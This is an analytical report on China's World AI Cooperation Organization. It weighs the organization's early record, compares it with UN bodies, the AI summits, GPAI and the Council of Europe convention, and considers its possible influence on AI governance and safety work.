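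The training pledge is also modest, averaging 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members. If they shared the places equally, each would get about 38 over five years, or fewer than eight a year. That could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, especially if the courses are long, but it would not train a national workforce.

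In October, China released a progress report on its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a forum in Xiong'an. Asked about it on 26 October, Guo said the Global South needed greater capacity and representation. Xinhua's account of his answer contains no figures for people trained, centres opened or warning systems installed. Even impressive figures would be weak evidence about WAICO, because the plan dates from 2024 and WAICO's founding agreement only from July 2026.

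WAICO's own record is much shorter. ChinaTechNews wrote in August that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai, but it named no staff, and Chinese officials were still preparing WAICO's launch in November. The Guangming Daily commentary insists that China did not create WAICO for show and wants it to do practical work. The evidence so far best fits the sceptics' account, but WAICO has not started work, so it has had no chance to prove them wrong.

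### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

WAICO's first budget and list of projects will be the most useful evidence of whose interests it serves. If the Council pays for work that China was not already doing, or helps a member obtain technology from Brazil or Russia as readily as from China, the supporters' case will be much stronger. If the list consists of Chinese training courses and weather systems already under way, Blablová will have been right that WAICO is a container for existing Chinese projects.

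Whether Caster's prediction comes true depends on what WAICO teaches and recommends. Course materials that treated censorship or mass surveillance as normal parts of AI safety would support his prediction, as would technical standards that made such systems easier to install. Materials that covered privacy, independent courts and limits on state power would be evidence against it. It would also matter whether journalists and civil society groups could attend meetings and read the documents.

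Researchers would have to look at what members buy to find out whether standards are spreading with Chinese products. They could compare signatories with similar countries that did not sign, to see whether signatories adopted more Chinese models after joining. If adoption rose in both groups, that would suggest price and quality were the cause. It would also help to know how many member governments could switch to another supplier without rebuilding their systems.

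Disagreements with China would be the hardest test of the claim that developing countries gain a voice. If the Council rejected a Chinese proposal, or adopted one that China had opposed, that would show that the other members had real influence. Years of unanimous decisions would be harder to interpret, because members might be either agreeing with China or deferring to it.

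## How it compares with UN bodies and AI summits

Governments already discuss AI in several other forums. The United Nations has the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts who review research. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has drawn up a convention on AI. The table compares these forums and agreements with WAICO as of late 2026.

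| Institution | Legal basis | Membership | Permanent staff | Power to bind states | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Treaty, apparently not yet in force | 38 signatories, open to all states | Secretariat planned | None known over national AI policy | Capacity building, matching needs with technology |
| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly resolution | All 193 UN members | Four UN offices share the task | None | Discussion among governments and others |
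| Scientific Panel | Same resolution | 40 experts | UN staff support it | None | Annual review of research on AI |
| AI summits | None; each host issues invitations | Varies | None | None | Declarations and voluntary pledges |
| GPAI | Terms agreed by governments; part of the OECD since 2024 | 44 members when it joined the OECD | OECD staff | None | Expert projects and policy advice |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not yet in force | 21 signatories, one ratification | Council of Europe staff | Yes, once in force, for those that ratify | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

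WAICO would be the only one with a founding treaty, a secretariat of its own and membership open to every state.

### Permanence and legal force

The UN bodies are almost as new as WAICO. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nine days before the signing in Shanghai. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together every UN member, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part.

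The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Its recurring themes included the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) had predicted in March that the Dialogue would determine whether the principles of that year's New Delhi summit became enforceable global standards, but a co-chairs' summary cannot settle that. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity because there are fewer and fewer other ways to cooperate.

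The Scientific Panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews (2026) reported. China voted for the UN panel while it was preparing its own organization.

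Summits depend much more on the host government. After Bletchley Park, they moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Each host can change the agenda, and no permanent staff follows up on the previous summit's promises. WAICO's Secretariat could provide that continuity for its own members.

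SESEC calls WAICO a "developing-country-oriented counterpart" to GPAI. The comparison fits what the two bodies do better than how they are set up, since GPAI, unlike WAICO, has no founding treaty. Governments can join both. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia all belonged to GPAI before they signed WAICO's agreement.

The Council of Europe's convention would impose the firmest duties, but ratification has been slow. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and by October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Magliveras wrote in August that nobody had, but the Council of Europe (2026) had announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* says the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU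 is not a member, so the convention still needs all three from members.

Even a binding convention leaves governments some choice. The Dutch record shows that Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures" for them. Georgia has signed both this convention and WAICO's agreement. The two are compatible because the convention sets duties on human rights and the agreement sets up an organization for cooperation. WAICO's agreement is almost two years younger but could well enter into force first, because it needs fewer ratifications and seems to require less of its members.

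### Guterres in Shanghai

Chinese officials present WAICO as supporting the UN. Its functions include aligning its work with the UN's, and one of its announced priorities is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue and the Panel. António Guterres gave this account some backing by attending the signing and speaking at WAIC the next day.

Guterres mentioned WAICO once in the UN's transcript, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). He called China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO "its natural development". He also praised China's open-source strategy and its part in the UN's first resolution on AI capacity building.

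Soon after mentioning WAICO in his speech, Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xinhua quoted the line in its report on WAICO's creation but left out the next sentence: "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Guterres meant the UN's dialogue, but someone who read only Xinhua's report could easily think he meant WAICO. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) covers the same speech without mentioning WAICO.

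Guterres also used the speech to seek support for two UN projects. One is a network of training and research centres for developing countries, to which more than 20 governments, including China's, have nominated centres. The other is a Global Fund for AI, and he promised recommendations on it soon. Both overlap with WAICO's planned capacity building.

His visit is good evidence that the UN's leadership does not see WAICO as hostile, but not that the UN has endorsed the organization or agreed to work with it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists him as attending, not signing, and he could not have joined on the UN's behalf because only states can be members. He also had other reasons to go, since China is the second-largest contributor to the UN's budget and he wanted its help with the network and the fund. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so any working relationship will depend on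 his successor and the UN's member states.

### Agreement in Shanghai, influence in New York

Observers disagreed about WAICO's purpose from the start. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) cites a Japanese newspaper that saw China as eager to assert itself in setting international rules, and a Spanish-language one that saw China as committed to multilateralism.

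*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) gives an account in which both could be right. Arindrajit Basu, who studies disputes over cyberspace at Leiden University, expected WAICO to "complement" China's efforts at the UN. China would first use the organization to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance, then draw on it to coordinate positions in UN forums. Unlike the official Chinese claim, this account describes WAICO as complementing Chinese diplomacy at the UN, which may or may not help the UN itself.

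China has already worked this way without WAICO. According to Basu, China and Zambia co-chair a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity building, made up of about eighty countries and UN entities. A core of the group proposed the capacity-building resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. In the AI governance plan it unveiled in Shanghai a year later, China calls the UN the "main channel" for global governance. Basu thinks China favours the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control that body.

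WAICO would not give China control of a UN vote. If all 193 members took part in an ordinary General Assembly vote, a majority would be 97, so WAICO's 38 signatories would need 59 more votes. The Group of Friends is already about twice WAICO's size. WAICO's advantage would be in preparation, because its staff could draft a text and its members could agree on the wording in Shanghai before going to New York. That could matter a good deal in the Dialogue, where the first outcome was a summary rather than a vote, because the co-chairs would find it hard to leave out a request made by 38 delegations.

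Governments can legitimately coordinate their positions at the UN, as EU members and the developing countries in the Group of 77 do. Basu worries about the content of those positions, because China's approach to AI puts state control ahead of individual liberties. But Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt that approach wholesale. Many of them see value in human rights safeguards and want to deal with several powers at once. Basu wrote in May that they had not backed Beijing's new institutions. Dozens of governments have since signed up to WAICO, but they can join and still disagree with China about rights.

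Magliveras argues that the UN's resolutions, Dialogue and Panel cannot produce hard law, meaning rules that legally bind states, and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. He thinks AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of the Dialogue if WAICO did produce binding rules. He also thinks that if the Panel had to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's work would surely be one of the cornerstones.

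He is right that the UN has produced no binding AI rules, but "cannot" is too strong for the UN as a whole. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, so its members can negotiate a technology treaty when enough of them want one, but they have not chosen to do so on AI. WAICO would face the same reluctance, since it has no known power to impose rules on its members' AI policies. The Panel is also unlikely to draft such rules, because its job is to assess research. WAICO could more easily fill a smaller gap by giving governments a place to prepare proposals between the UN's meetings.

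Suppose WAICO's members agree on guidelines for buying AI systems for schools and bring them to the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the UN has nothing comparable, delegates may welcome the draft and improve it. WAICO would then have supported the UN, but it would also have given China, as host and leading member, early influence over the text, as Basu expects. A ready-made draft will have more influence when the UN has prepared less, so Magliveras's argument makes Basu's more plausible.

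### Joint programmes, votes and standards

WAICO and the UN could cooperate most easily through the UN's capacity-building network. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an AI centre in Kenya, says that his university and Fudan University in Shanghai already belong to the network, and that these links could speed up WAICO's work. His remarks appear in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), a collection of comments that a Fudan research centre compiled from Chinese state media. In the same collection, Golestan Sally Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, says "We very much hope to be invited to participate", and observes that WAICO has so far been mainly an arrangement between countries.

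An invitation would be a small but useful sign of cooperation. WAICO could also run courses through the UN network so that a ministry in a country such as Lesotho did not have to apply to two programmes for the same training. Funding would be a harder test. Even if officials described WAICO and the proposed Global Fund for AI as partners, the two would be competing for the same limited funds if China and other members paid for WAICO projects but gave nothing to the Global Fund.

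WAICO's members already agree on many development questions, so a shared UN vote for more training would reveal little about WAICO's influence. A better test would be a vote on an issue where they had previously disagreed, such as human rights language in a resolution on AI. If Brazil and South Africa moved towards China's position after a WAICO meeting, that would support Basu's prediction. This coordination would become rivalry with the UN if members also refused to reopen in the Dialogue what they had settled in Shanghai, because most UN members would then have no real part in the decision. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, UN officials have said that the Dialogue should complement existing initiatives and not centralize governance. On that view, WAICO's existence alone does not harm the UN.

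Separate technical standards could cause more lasting division. If WAICO's members agreed on a method for testing translation systems and then proposed it to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, other countries could help revise it. If members instead required a WAICO method that conflicted with international standards, a company selling the same product in Kenya and Germany might have to test it twice. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of China's regulatory standards to raise costs for American firms and make exporting easier for Chinese ones. They are writing about Chinese standards in general, and WAICO has not yet issued any standards of its own.

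### Safety at the summits and in WAICO

The AI summits initially focused on severe risks. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU issued a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China joined it, as did Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which have since signed WAICO's agreement. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio. In Seoul the following year, 16 companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold back a model. These promises were voluntary, but outsiders could check whether the companies kept them.

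Later summits paid more attention to growth and access. Basu recounts that at the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as a hindrance and said the priority was to win the AI race. A year later in New Delhi, the US delegation promoted American chips and software. The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit plan to divide its agenda between prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI.

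WAICO therefore starts with an emphasis close to the one the summits have moved towards. Its purposes include reducing risk, but China has announced no plan for it to test models, collect reports of accidents or prepare for severe harm. Some early coverage suggested a larger role in safety. In 2025, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* said the proposed body would set inclusive standards on safety, ethics and interoperability. China's 2025 action plan also covers safety, according to Basu, so officials could build on it if they wanted WAICO to work on safety.

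In Shanghai, Guterres called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment. "Systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders," he said. He did not assign this work to WAICO or any other body. The UN is further ahead in assessing AI's risks and benefits, because its Panel has already started. WAICO's founding agreement does not set up a scientific committee, though its Council could create one.

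Testing AI models would fit well with capacity building. Developers often test their models most thoroughly in English and Chinese, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a less common language. People in WAICO's member countries speak hundreds of languages. A course that taught officials in Kazakhstan or Mozambique to test models in their own languages would give those countries a useful skill and give developers information they may lack.

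Incident reporting would also suit countries that rely on the same few models. If a Zambian hospital found that an open-weight model recommended dangerous doses of a drug, every other member using that model would want to know quickly. The Secretariat could circulate a warning even if it had no power to punish the developer. Members would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and trust the Secretariat to publish reports even when they embarrassed a Chinese company.

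WAICO could do more about severe risks from Chinese models than from American ones, because the companies that build the American models are outside its membership. China would still have to agree. For example, the Council could recommend that, before releasing a model's parameters, developers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If China applied this recommendation to its own companies, people far beyond WAICO's membership would benefit, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

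### Whether the United States could take part

In a July podcast, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy asked whether the United States could engage with WAICO. One segment covers whether Americans see the organization as a geopolitical instrument or a public good, and another covers practical US-China cooperation within it. The host and one guest work at Chinese universities, and the other guest is a former policy director for Meta in Greater China. The choice of topics shows that some Chinese specialists think US engagement is worth discussing, though none of the three speaks for either government.

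Under the founding agreement, the United States could apply to join, or the Council could admit it as an observer, which would let American officials follow the work without ratifying a treaty. Nothing in US policy suggests that it will try to do either, and the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica suggests that it won't. Basu finds only one diplomatic aim in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. American officials could try to do that as observers in WAICO, but Washington would first have to accept that the organization was worth attending.

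The US objection extends beyond Chinese institutions. Washington voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members, even though China, Russia and European governments supported them. The US signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. Working closely with the UN would therefore not necessarily make WAICO more attractive to the current administration.

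The United States and China can still deal with each other outside WAICO. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. WAICO could not have hosted that agreement because it covers only civilian AI. On civilian risks, a more realistic first step would be for American and Chinese scientists to compare testing methods at the Geneva summit or through the UN. WAICO could then teach officials in its member states the agreed methods without the United States having to join.
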